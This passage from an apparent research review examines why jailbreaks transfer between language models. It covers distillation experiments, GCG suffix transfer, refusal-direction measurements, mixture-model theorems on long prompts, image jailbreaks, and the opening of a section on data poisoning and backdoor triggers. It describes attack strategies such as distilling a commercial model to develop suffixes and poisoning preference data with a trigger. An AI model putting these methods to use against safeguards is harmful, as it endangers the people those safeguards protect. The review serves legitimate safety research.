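Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity itself matters by changing it through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher answered only harmless instructions. Because further training can weaken a model's refusals, the researchers also trained the student on 5,120 examples of its own refusals of harmful requests.

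They did this for three student-teacher pairs. Qwen2.5 14B changed the most, with its similarity to a large Gemma 2 model rising from 0.28 to 0.42. Similarity in the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation within one family, from the 8B to the 3B version of Llama 3, hardly changed the similarity, perhaps because those models were already about as similar as their sizes allowed.

The researchers then treated the student as the source and the teacher as the target, measuring how well existing jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked on the teacher. The transfer score rose during distillation for all three pairs, especially when the researchers counted only the strongest jailbreaks. The teacher and the list of jailbreaks stayed the same, so the increase means that a jailbreak's strength on the student became a better guide to its success on the teacher, not that the teacher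 became easier to attack.

In a second test, closer to a real attack, the researchers used GCG to make new suffixes on each student before and after distillation. Those made after distillation worked better on the teachers. An attacker could in principle do the same with a commercial model, training a copy on its answers to harmless questions and developing the suffixes on that copy. The company would see no harmful requests until the attacker tried the finished suffixes.

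The distillation experiment is better evidence of cause than the correlation, but it is small, with three pairs of models, one training setting and one method of making new suffixes. Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, but the rise in transfer did not follow the same curve. The researchers suggest that this is because they measured similarity at a single layer. Alternatively, the student may have also learned something from the teacher that the similarity score does not capture.

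The result supports the guess about Vicuna by showing that training a source model on a target's outputs can make attacks transfer to that target, even if all those outputs are harmless. It does not measure how much this contributed to transfer in 2023, because the distillation experiment used neither Vicuna nor a GPT model, and Vicuna's training differed from one round of distillation on selected data. A more direct test would run GCG on two versions of the same base model, one trained on ChatGPT's answers and one on answers from another source, and compare how often each version's suffixes worked on GPT-3.5.

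### Personas, ciphers and other languages

In the same study, jailbreaks that use a persona transferred far more often than those that use a cipher. Angell and colleagues suggest that attacks in ordinary language exploit features that models' internal representations share, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models.

Xu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tested 13 attacks. They made the prompts on DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, then tried them on three open models: Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows ten of the attacks. The transfer ratio is the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source, averaged over the pairs of models.

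| Attack | Main method | Success on targets | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Template and token search | 43% | 0.46 |
| PAP | Persuasion | 36% | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM | Request hidden in a harmless-looking task | 32% | 0.43 |
| ActorBreaker | Conversation over several turns | 31% | 0.62 |
| PAIR | Prompts by an attacking model | 28% | 1.34 |
| MultiJail | Translation | 19% | 0.95 |
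| DrAttack | Human-designed strategy | 11% | 2.62 |
| GPTFuzzer | Variations on templates | 8% | 0.31 |
| Best-of-N | Random variation | 4% | 0.42 |
| CipherChat | Cipher | 4% | 0.14 |

Persuasion kept most of its effect on the new models, while the cipher lost nearly all of its effect. Among the other attacks in the table, those in ordinary language did not consistently transfer better than those using unusual text. Translated requests worked about as well on the target models as on the source models, but the templates used by GPTFuzzer transferred poorly.

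Another, simpler explanation for the cipher result is that some models cannot read ciphers. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, for example, GPT-3.5 mostly gave unclear replies to requests in Base64. Among the four source models here, CipherChat worked on about 40% of requests with the two large ones, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude, but on only 14% to 21% with the two small ones. All three targets were much smaller than DeepSeek-V3. However, size does not fully explain the result, because CipherChat succeeded 68% of the time on Mistral 7B in another part of the study. Researchers could separate inability from refusal by sending harmless requests in the same cipher and checking whether the target answers them correctly.

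The transfer ratio can be high even for an attack that rarely works. DrAttack has the highest ratio but succeeded on only 11% of requests to the targets. It worked 2.5% of the time on Claude, so with Claude as the source, a 10% success rate on a target would give a ratio of 4. Xu and colleagues attribute ratios above 1 to targets with weaker protection than the source, which is plausible for small open models. The ratio would then partly reflect differences in the two models' safety training, not just the attack.

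### How suffixes push a model away from refusal

Similarity between models does not explain what effect a successful suffix has inside the target model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied that effect in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They used the refusal direction, r, which is the difference between a model's average activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones.

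As Arditi and colleagues had shown, adding r to a model's activity makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. Ball and colleagues used r to define three measurements for a request and a suffix. If h is the list of numbers for the model's activity in one layer at the end of the plain request, and h′ is the same list after adding the suffix, then

refusal connection = h · r

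suffix push = h · r − h′ · r

orthogonal shift = length of the part of (h′ − h) at right angles to r

The refusal connection measures how strongly the plain request activates refusal. The push measures how much the suffix reduces that activation, and the orthogonal shift measures how much the suffix changes the activity in directions perpendicular to r. For example, suppose the activity consists of two numbers and r is (1, 0). If a suffix moves the activity from (4, 1) to (1, 5), the refusal connection is 4, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

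The researchers used 100 harmful requests and four models: Qwen2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. They ran GCG 100 times for each request with different random seeds, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, or 990,000 combinations per model. A model judged the replies and agreed with human raters 98.65% of the time in a validation test.

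They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of success change with each measurement. The regression accounted for some requests being easier and some suffixes being stronger in general. The table gives the change in the logarithm of the odds when one measurement rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages.

| Measurement | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
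|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connection | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

On Qwen2.5, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by e^3.05, or about 21, which would raise a 5% chance of success to 53%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase would raise it only to 13%. The push had the largest effect of any factor on every model except Vicuna, where the refusal connection mattered more. The orthogonal shift had smaller effects, raising the odds of success on some models and lowering them on others.

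When the researchers tested each measurement alone, the refusal connection had a significant effect only on Vicuna. This makes sense if jailbreak success depends on how much refusal activation remains after the suffix is added, because that remainder, h′ · r, equals the refusal connection minus the push. A request with a strong connection may still be easy to jailbreak if it also gives the suffix more activation to remove.

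Ball and colleagues also found that a suffix transfers only slightly better between requests with similar meanings. Similarity in meaning explained at most 5% of the variation in success, compared with 19% to 69% for the three measurements and their interactions. On Qwen2.5, where the effect of meaning was largest, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity would raise a 5% chance of success to 9%. A suffix made for a request about fraud may therefore work almost as well on one about weapons as on another about fraud.

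These results are less predictive than they may seem. Measuring the push requires running the target model on the request with the suffix attached and recording its activity just before the reply. The model may already be close to complying at that point, so the push could be an early sign of success as well as a cause. An attacker also cannot measure the push on a commercial model.

### Changing the request and the search

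Two experiments tested whether changing these quantities changes transfer. In one, Ball and colleagues had Vicuna write ten rephrasings of each request and measured the refusal connection of each version. Rephrasings with a stronger connection were harder to jailbreak, as expected, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen2.5 and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. The refusal connection explained less than 1% of the variation on Qwen2.5 and about 3% on Llama 3.2.

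In the other experiment, they added a term to GCG's loss that rewards a larger push. They tested six weights for this term on Llama 3.2, with 100 suffixes for each of 20 requests. The best weight raised success from 1.4% to 2.1% of 40,000 combinations, while the two worst lowered it to about 1%. A term that rewards the orthogonal shift raised success from 1.5% to 2.7%, but that test had only 2,000 combinations, so the difference is 24 successes.

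The improvements support the regression, but they are small, and the researchers found the best weights on the same requests they used to report the gain. IRIS, Huang and colleagues' method based on the refusal direction, improved GCG's results on Llama 3 far more, so the weak result here does not mean that attacking the refusal direction is ineffective. Both of these experiments by Ball and colleagues measured transfer between requests on one model, and neither showed that a larger push on the source model makes a suffix work on a different model.

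### A one-sided exchange between Llama and Qwen

Ball and colleagues tested transfer between one pair of models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B. Suffixes made on Llama worked on Qwen much more often than suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama. From Llama to Qwen, success was again more likely with a larger push and less likely with a stronger refusal connection. From Qwen to Llama, so few suffixes worked that the regression found no significant effects.

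The researchers describe Llama as the better protected of the two models, and suffixes made on Qwen worked for many more requests on Qwen itself than Llama's suffixes did on Llama. The simplest explanation for the asymmetry is that Qwen is an easy target for almost any suffix. Searching against a well-protected model may also find suffixes with a stronger effect. Researchers could test both sets of suffixes on a third model to distinguish between these explanations.

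Similarity alone cannot explain why transfer is easier in one direction, because two models are equally similar whichever one is the source. Strength on the source model, the second factor that Angell and colleagues identified, does not explain it either, since a suffix can be strong on Qwen simply because Qwen is weak. A full explanation also has to include how well the target resists attacks in general.

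### A mechanism shared by different jailbreaks

The refusal direction can explain why persuasion and personas transfer only if it matters for attacks other than GCG. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared how several kinds of jailbreak change a model's activity. They used the prompts of one kind to calculate a "jailbreak vector", a direction in the model's activity associated with that attack. They could then use the vector to make other kinds of jailbreak less effective, even when the prompts had little similarity in meaning.

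This suggests that different jailbreaks share at least one internal effect. The researchers looked for this effect along a direction that represents the model's estimate of how harmful a prompt is. They found that most of the effective jailbreaks substantially reduced activity along that direction, which resembles the shift away from refusal.

However, the size of the reduction in perceived harmfulness did not clearly match how often a jailbreak worked, and the pattern was weaker in MPT 7B. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* suggests that a model may sometimes register a request as harmful but follow the instructions anyway. This fits the experiments by Hoang and colleagues, in which models good at judging harm still produced harmful output. The evidence that jailbreaks reduce perceived harmfulness is also correlational. The vector result is stronger because the researchers intervened in the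 model, but a vector could make attacks less effective by making the model more cautious about everything. Testing the same vector on harmless requests would show how much of the effect this explains.

### A hundred suffixes per request

The most successful recent transfer results come from using many suffixes. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small network to generate new suffixes that resemble existing ones. They used 1,686 GCG suffixes published by Ben-Tov and colleagues, about three quarters of them made on Gemma 2 2B and the rest on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. None of these models was a target. Once trained, the network generates 100 suffixes in about 0.04 seconds, whereas GCG took about six minutes per request.

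For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers tried 100 suffixes and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. The attack succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 45% of requests to GPT-4o. It succeeded on every request to three newer open models, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral Small 24B and Olmo 3.1 32B. The Mistral and Olmo models come from different families than the source models and are much larger.

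These results depended on the number of suffixes, as the tests on Llama 2 13B show. The last column gives the expected rate if each suffix independently had a 5% chance of success.

| Suffixes tried per request | Measured success | Expected from independent 5% chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The measured rates are close to what a weak attack would achieve through repetition alone. This helps reconcile SALSA's results with those of Meade and colleagues. A single suffix can transfer as poorly as they found, but an attacker who tries 100 different suffixes may still succeed on nearly every request. A service could make such an attack much harder by limiting repeated attempts or watching for gibberish.

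The results on newer models would be more convincing if the researchers had compared them with 100 random suffixes or 100 repetitions of the plain request, not just other optimized attacks. Repetition alone had reached 83% in one test of Llama 2 7B. Making 100 tries also gives the judge more chances to make an error. People rated 20 of SALSA's successful responses as quite harmful on average, 4.26 out of 5, but those responses came from Mistral 7B, not the newer models.

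The tests on GPT-4o had a more useful control, which was to draw 100 suffixes directly from the original collection. These succeeded on 32% of requests, compared with 45% for suffixes written by the network. Rajput and Subramanyam take this as evidence that the network learned more than it was shown. But the difference could be due to chance, because there were only 100 requests and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (24% to 42% and 36% to 55%).

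That control is also relevant to the guess about Vicuna. A rival method trained on suffixes made on Llama 2 succeeded on 1% of requests to GPT-4o, and on 22% when its training also included suffixes made on Vicuna and Guanaco. This fits the idea that training the source model on ChatGPT's outputs helps transfer. But the collection behind SALSA contained no suffixes from Vicuna and did at least as well without any further learning. Training on ChatGPT's outputs is apparently not necessary for transfer to an OpenAI model, although Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 were all trained after ChatGPT's release, and their training data may include some of its text.

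### Shared representations or weak refusal

Similarity between models and the push away from refusal could both explain transfer, because they concern different steps. Similarity may determine whether a suffix has the same effect inside two models. To succeed, the suffix must push the target away from refusal, and the target's safety training determines how large that push must be.

The distillation experiment supports similarity as a cause of transfer, since only the source changed and the target stayed the same. There is no comparable evidence that the refusal direction causes transfer between models. Most of the evidence from Ball and colleagues concerns different requests to the same model, and their only informative result between models comes from one pair, with attacks transferred in one direction. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) also supports a role for similarity, reporting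 that attacks on internal representations transfer only when the models' representations are sufficiently aligned.

But similarity cannot explain the asymmetry between Llama and Qwen, or why suffixes transfer so easily to models that only imitate good responses. Models in one family tend to be similar, so if similarity were enough, we would also expect suffixes to transfer between two sizes of Llama 2, and they do not. They may fail to transfer there because they are weak even on their own source models.

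If both explanations hold, a suffix's push on two models should match more closely when the models are similar, and the suffix should work if the push is large enough for the target. Neither Angell and colleagues nor Ball and colleagues measured both quantities on the same pairs of models. Until someone does, similarity is the better-supported explanation for why a source model is useful, and differences in protection better explain why some targets resist.

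### Little evidence from current commercial models

The evidence for both explanations comes from open models, because researchers need a model's weights to measure similarity or the refusal direction. Angell and colleagues studied 20 models, Ball and colleagues used four, and Xu and colleagues targeted three, all of them open. Most had fewer than 35 billion weights. The tests on commercial models mainly involve GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and early versions of Claude, all of which newer models have since replaced.

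A failed attack on a commercial service may mean that the model was robust to it, a filter caught the prompt, or the company had already blocked the string. Meade and colleagues left most of their commercial results out of the main analysis for this reason. When an attack succeeds, an outsider cannot tell whether the service's model resembles the source model or merely has weak protection.

In FAR.AI's tests, the closest recent evidence, no fixed combination of techniques was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests do not measure transfer in the same sense, because they did not involve developing attacks on a particular source model. Still, the results make it unwise to assume that a 100% success rate on Olmo or Mistral would carry over to the best-protected services.

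## Mathematical models of transfer and its limits

Experiments show that attacks transfer more often between similar models, but they do not explain why an attack developed on one network affects another at all. Researchers have proposed several mathematical explanations. Each greatly simplifies real models, so it matters which simplifications its results depend on.

### Input-space and representation-space attacks

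A neural network converts its input into a representation, a list of numbers that its later layers work on. An input-space attack changes the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt, and a representation-space attack changes the list of numbers directly. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that an input-space attack can transfer perfectly between two networks while a representation-space attack almost entirely fails to transfer.

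The proof uses a very simple network, which multiplies a representation φ(x) by a list of weights w to get a single number:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network computes the same function in a different way. Let Q be an invertible matrix, which means that another matrix, Q⁻¹, undoes its effect. The second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped. The two changes cancel:

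(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

Both networks therefore give the same output for every input, including those an attacker has altered, so an attack on the input harms both equally.

Suppose instead that the attacker adds a list of numbers d to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · d, and the second's by (Qᵀw) · d, which equals w · (Qd). The harm is the same only if

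w · (Qd) = w · d

The paper gives the condition as Qᵀw = w, meaning both networks have the same output weights. That stricter condition is necessary only if every d must do equal harm.

For example, let w be (1, 0) and φ(x) be (2, 5), so the first network's output is 2. If Q is a 90-degree rotation, the second network has the representation (5, −2) and the weights (0, −1), and its output is also 2. Adding (1, 0) to both representations raises the first output to 3 but leaves the second at 2.

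### How much harm survives a random rotation

Gupta and colleagues also calculated how much harm transfers when Q is a random rotation or reflection. An attacker who can only add a list d of limited length does the most harm to the first network by pointing d in the same direction as w. The share of this harm that reaches the second network is

R = w · (Qw) / (w · w)

which is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Since Qw points in a random direction, R behaves like one coordinate of a random list of length 1. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so R² averages 1/H. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is about

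√(2 / (πH))

Several language models with seven or eight billion weights have representations of 4,096 numbers. For H = 4,096, the formula gives √(2 / 12,868), or about 1.2%. Half the time R is negative and the attack pushes the second network the opposite way, so the average of R, counting its sign, is zero.

The chance of a large transfer of harm falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. By the paper's bound, the chance that at least a tenth of the harm transfers in 4,096 dimensions is below 3 in a billion. The paper's claim that the harm itself falls exponentially is incorrect, because the average amount transferred falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions, so halving it takes four times as many dimensions.

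Real models do not satisfy the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the two networks compute exactly the same function, which guarantees that input-space attacks transfer perfectly. Two real language models may agree on ordinary requests and still respond differently to a garbled suffix, as the many failed transfers of GCG suffixes show. Real networks also pass an altered representation through many nonlinear layers instead of a single multiplication. Models trained on similar text may develop similar representations, in which case Q would be far from random. The proof shows that identical behaviour is not enough for a representation-space attack to transfer, but it cannot show how often either kind of attack transfers in practice.

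### Tests on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues then tested the distinction on real networks. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points, and searched for a single change that would make 20 images of one class look like another class. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on new classifiers as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Changes to the inner layers worked much less often on new classifiers, though some attacks on the first inner layer transferred a little, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much. Attacking up to seven classifiers at once did not improve transfer.

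For language models, the representation-space attack was a soft prompt, which consists of embeddings that the attacker can set to any values, whether or not they match real tokens. The researchers optimised 80 soft prompts against one model, using harmful requests from AdvBench, and inserted them into other models with embeddings of the same size. Across eight models, the soft prompts almost never worked on a model other than the one attacked. However, the search was unstable and some soft prompts barely worked on their own source model, which weakens this evidence.

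Soft prompts transferred between 13 versions of one small Llama 3 model, saved at different stages of fine-tuning on three datasets. Many worked as well on the other versions as on the source version. For the same text, these versions' representations pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

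A second similarity measure, CKA, was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. CKA does not change when one model's representations are rotated, so it cannot detect the mismatch that prevents a soft prompt from transferring in the proof. The nearest-neighbour measure that Angell and colleagues used to study text jailbreaks has the same limitation. Such measures may help to predict the transfer of text attacks but would be poor predictors of soft prompt transfer.

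### Why image jailbreaks failed to transfer

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. Many consist of an image encoder, a language model, and a small network between them called a projector, which converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process like token embeddings. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so an image is easier to optimise than a text suffix. Researchers therefore expected image jailbreaks to transfer at least as well as text jailbreaks.

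Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer, using more than 40 models with public weights. Their images always worked on the attacked model, and a single image could jailbreak eight models at once. But the images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model.

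Adversarial images transferred to some extent between almost identical models. When models had the same starting point and differed only in extra training data, an image made to attack one model raised another's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Attacking eight very similar models at once produced images that worked almost perfectly on a ninth. The one exception was a model whose developers had trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model.

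Gupta and colleagues attribute the failure of image attacks to transfer between vision-language models to the projector. They found that no two models had similar representations of images just after this stage, although models with the same language model had similar ones again by the last layer. When they skipped the image and optimised the projector's output directly, the attack transferred. They also used GCG to make text suffixes on pairs of these models. A single suffix's success rate could range from 0% to 100% across the other 14 models, so text attacks can transfer where image attacks do not, but not reliably.

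Gupta and colleagues argue that, from the language model's side, an image behaves more like a change to the representation than like an input. This explanation goes beyond the proof, because an image is also an input, and two networks that compute the same function must respond identically to any image. The claim is about how projectors differ, and the evidence for it comes from the measurements, not the proof. The exception that Schaeffer and colleagues found supports the claim, since that model's projector was trained differently.

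The other failure was with Chameleon models, which have no projector and convert images into tokens. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, had to replace this conversion with a smooth approximation to compute gradients. With one type of approximation, the images stopped working even on the source model once the normal conversion was restored, so those results are little evidence about transfer. With the other type, images made for individual requests still worked on 47.5% of 80 requests to the source model. They worked on none with a larger Chameleon model and on 10% with LLaVA-1.6, which answered 8.8% without an attack. GCG suffixes reached 41% on LLaVA-1.6 but only 6% on the larger Chameleon, so that model was hard to attack with text as well as images. Gupta and colleagues suspect that Chameleon models also represent images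 differently from one another, but they did not test this.

Image jailbreaks can transfer between models if the search for the image is restricted. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, kept the image from depending on fragile details of one model. A single image made on one model, combined with a text instruction, then worked on 58% of AdvBench requests across four other open models, while the text instruction alone worked on 25%. On three small commercial models and a milder set of requests, the attack succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 20% for plain requests. The optimised image contained shapes resembling letters, which many vision-language models learn to read. The failures of 2024 therefore reflect the kind of image that an unrestricted search finds, not a general limit on images.

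### Drawing out a rare behaviour with a long prompt

Transfer would matter less if safety training could make a model safe against every prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that it cannot do so as long as it leaves some probability of bad behaviour. Like the earlier example with a safe and a harmful mode, their argument treats the model as a mixture, with a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

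P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before the model receives a prompt. Text that this component is more likely to generate raises that weight.

A simplified version shows how quickly this happens. Suppose α is 0.001, and each token of the prompt provides 0.1 nats of evidence for the bad component. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and 0.1 nats multiplies the odds by e^0.1, or about 1.105.) After n tokens, the odds of the bad component are

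(0.001 / 0.999) × e^(0.1n)

The odds are even when 0.1n = ln 999 ≈ 6.91, or after about 69 tokens. The table shows the bad component's weight after prompts of different lengths, both for this case and for one where its initial weight is a thousand times smaller.

| Tokens in the prompt | Starting weight 0.001 | Starting weight 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 50 | 13% | 0.01% |
| 69 | 50% | 0.1% |
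| 100 | 96% | 2% |
| 138 | 99.9% | 50% |

Making the bad component a thousand times rarer only doubles the length needed, because the length depends on the logarithm of α.

The theorem itself counts sentences and scores each one from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. It assumes that the bad component has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, after any prompt. It also assumes that each sentence the bad component writes provides, on average, more than β nats of evidence for it. Some prompt of length

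(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero. Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 for Llama models and that β is between 5 and 20. Even with the least favourable values, 30 and 5, and ε at 0.1, the formula gives about seven sentences.

Common safeguards lengthen the prompt an attacker needs without changing the conclusion. If a developer places safety instructions before the user's text, the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to their length. If the service generates n replies and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker needs an extra log(n)/β sentences. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more in total.

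To test the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to be disagreeable and prompted the original with sentences from the copy. The original became disagreeable after a few sentences, close to the three that their estimates implied, and a standard safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The fine-tuned copy is only a stand-in for the bad component, which nobody can extract from a real model. The tests covered disagreeable and anti-immigration statements, so they don't show how many sentences it would take to obtain dangerous instructions.

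### Why the argument needs a model of whole texts

The theorem depends on the mixture covering the prompt as well as the reply. In a joint distribution, each component gives the prompt a probability of its own. For a prompt x and a reply y, Bayes' rule gives

P(y | x) = v P₋(y | x) + (1 − v) P₊(y | x)

v = α P₋(x) / (α P₋(x) + (1 − α) P₊(x))

The attacker raises v by choosing an x that is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊. If the mixture described only replies, the bad component's weight could stay at α for every prompt. With α at 0.001, that component would then add at most 0.1 percentage points to the probability of any reply. A classifier that models only p(y | x) does not assign a probability to its input, so this argument does not apply to it, although other attacks may work.

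A chat model falls somewhere between the two, because instruction tuning usually trains the model to predict only the response. Safety training can also teach a model to refuse an unusual prompt, regardless of how probable the prompt is. A chat model's conditional probabilities need not follow from any simple mixture of speakers.

### Objections and replies

The theorem assumes that the model contains a component that stays bad after every prompt, and that evidence for this component keeps accumulating. Treating the model as a mixture adds no restriction, since any distribution can be written as one. The common summary, that a long enough prompt can draw out any behaviour with positive probability, is too broad because it omits these assumptions. For example, a model that ignores its prompt and writes a bad sentence 0.1% of the time has a positive probability of bad behaviour, but no prompt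 makes that behaviour more likely. The theorem excludes this model because it has no component that stays bad after every prompt.

Evidence on whether real models update like this is mixed. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for a property that any Bayesian learner must have. If the learner first generates extra examples from its own predictions, its forecast should not change on average, because it has learned nothing new. The forecasts of Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drifted in some of the synthetic tests, so these models are not exact Bayesian mixtures.

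The mixture assumption may predict attacks well even if it holds only roughly. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fitted a formula based on Bayes' rule to how models learn from examples in a prompt. It found that instruction and safety training made harmful behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B less probable at the start but no harder to bring back with examples, as Wolf and colleagues would predict. However, on synthetic data the formula fitted complete learning curves slightly worse than three alternatives, though it was the best at extending a curve from its first few points. A good fit is therefore only weak evidence that the models use Bayesian updating.

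A developer can also limit the length of prompts. In the simplified example, a limit of 50 tokens would keep the bad component's weight to 13%. Wolf and colleagues accept that limits could protect a well-aligned model in theory. But their formula gives a prompt length sufficient for an attack, and shorter prompts may also work. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) says that many-example attacks rely on long context windows, so strict limits would hinder them. Such limits would also prevent users from asking about long documents.

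Filters are a stronger objection, since the theorem is about a model and not a complete service. A separate classifier should, in principle, be able to detect a prompt that provides strong evidence for the bad component. If a filter could block every prompt with more than 3 nats of such evidence, the bad component's weight in the example would never exceed about 2%. In practice, nobody can measure this evidence exactly, and a novelist or researcher may have good reason to submit text that a badly behaved speaker would write. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on safety training alone, but it does not prove that every service can be broken.

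### Features that different models share

An older explanation of transfer comes from image classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers learn real patterns in their data that people cannot see. Let a feature be a function f that turns an image x into a number, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst small change to each image. A useful feature that is not robust helps on ordinary images, but an attacker can use it to mislead the classifier.

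To show that such features exist, the researchers altered training images very slightly so that a classifier mistook each for another class, then relabelled each image as that class. In one version, all images of a class received the same wrong label, so the whole dataset looked mislabelled to a person. A new classifier trained on these CIFAR-10 images still labelled 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, across ten classes. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns useful for classifying real images.

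If two classifiers learn the same fragile features, an attack on those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs and found that those that learned more from the mislabelled images were also fooled more often by attacks made using the original classifier. Five designs is a small sample, and not every attack works this way. They cite work by Nakkiran, who made adversarial examples that did not transfer and from which a new classifier could not learn useful features.

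Later studies disagree about how general these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, and uses this connection to make attacks that transfer well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that fragile features from ordinary classifiers were of little use to image models trained without labels, including diffusion models. Language models also learn mostly from unlabelled data, so the theory may not apply to them.

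A related theory concerns superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. A small change can therefore strengthen one feature while weakening another. In artificial settings, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that transfer rose from 5% to 98% as different models arranged their features more similarly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found about twice as much overlap in ordinary models as in robust ones. This theory is compatible with the proof by Gupta and colleagues, because rotating all of a model's features together does not change how much they overlap.

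### What each theory predicts

| Theory | When an attack should transfer | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Input and representation space | Text attacks: the models compute similar functions. Soft prompts: their representations also line up. | Soft prompts that work on many independently developed models |
| Mixture of components | The prompt is strong evidence for the bad component of both models | Success that stops rising as the evidence in the prompt grows |
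| Shared features | The models learned the same fragile features | Frequent transfer between models that learned different features |
| Superposition | Features overlap in similar ways in both models | Frequent transfer between models with very different overlaps |

The mixture theory explains the success of persuasion and many-example attacks better than that of GCG suffixes. Persuasive text and examples of compliance can be evidence about who is speaking, but it is hard to see why a badly behaved speaker would write gibberish. Shared features could explain why some garbled suffixes transfer. They could also explain why attacks on a student model transfer better when the student has been trained on another model's harmless answers, since the student may learn that model's features.

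A version of the mislabelling experiment could test this on text. Researchers would find suffixes that make one chat model refuse harmless requests, then train a second model to refuse only requests with those suffixes. If the second model also began to refuse harmful requests without the suffixes, the suffixes would have to contain features that models use to recognise harm. If it learned only to react to odd strings, shared features would be a less likely explanation for why suffixes transfer.

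## Poisoned training data: controlled experiments

Poisoning happens during training, whereas the attacks described so far work on a finished model. The developer trains on poisoned data and unknowingly teaches the model the unwanted behaviour. Researchers have poisoned models experimentally at every main stage of training. The amount of poisoned data needed depends on the behaviour, and for simple behaviours it hardly depends on the size of the training set.

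### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose an attacker adds examples in which the assistant answers harmful requests containing an odd phrase. Training on these examples makes harmful answers more probable, but the model could link those answers to either the phrase or the harmful subject. If the data also contain refusals of harmful requests without the phrase, the model can fit both sets of examples only if its reply depends on the phrase, which then acts as a backdoor trigger.

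Pretraining is the stage most open to outsiders, because much of the text comes from the public web. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. Instruction-tuning data are usually private, so an attacker might have to be one of the contractors who write the examples.

Someone who helps produce preference data can mark harmful replies as the better ones whenever the trigger is present. The scoring model learns this preference, and reinforcement learning passes it on to the chat model. This attack seems to require more poisoned data, perhaps partly because of the extra step through the scoring model. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data did not produce a universal backdoor.

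### Early studies of transfer and survival

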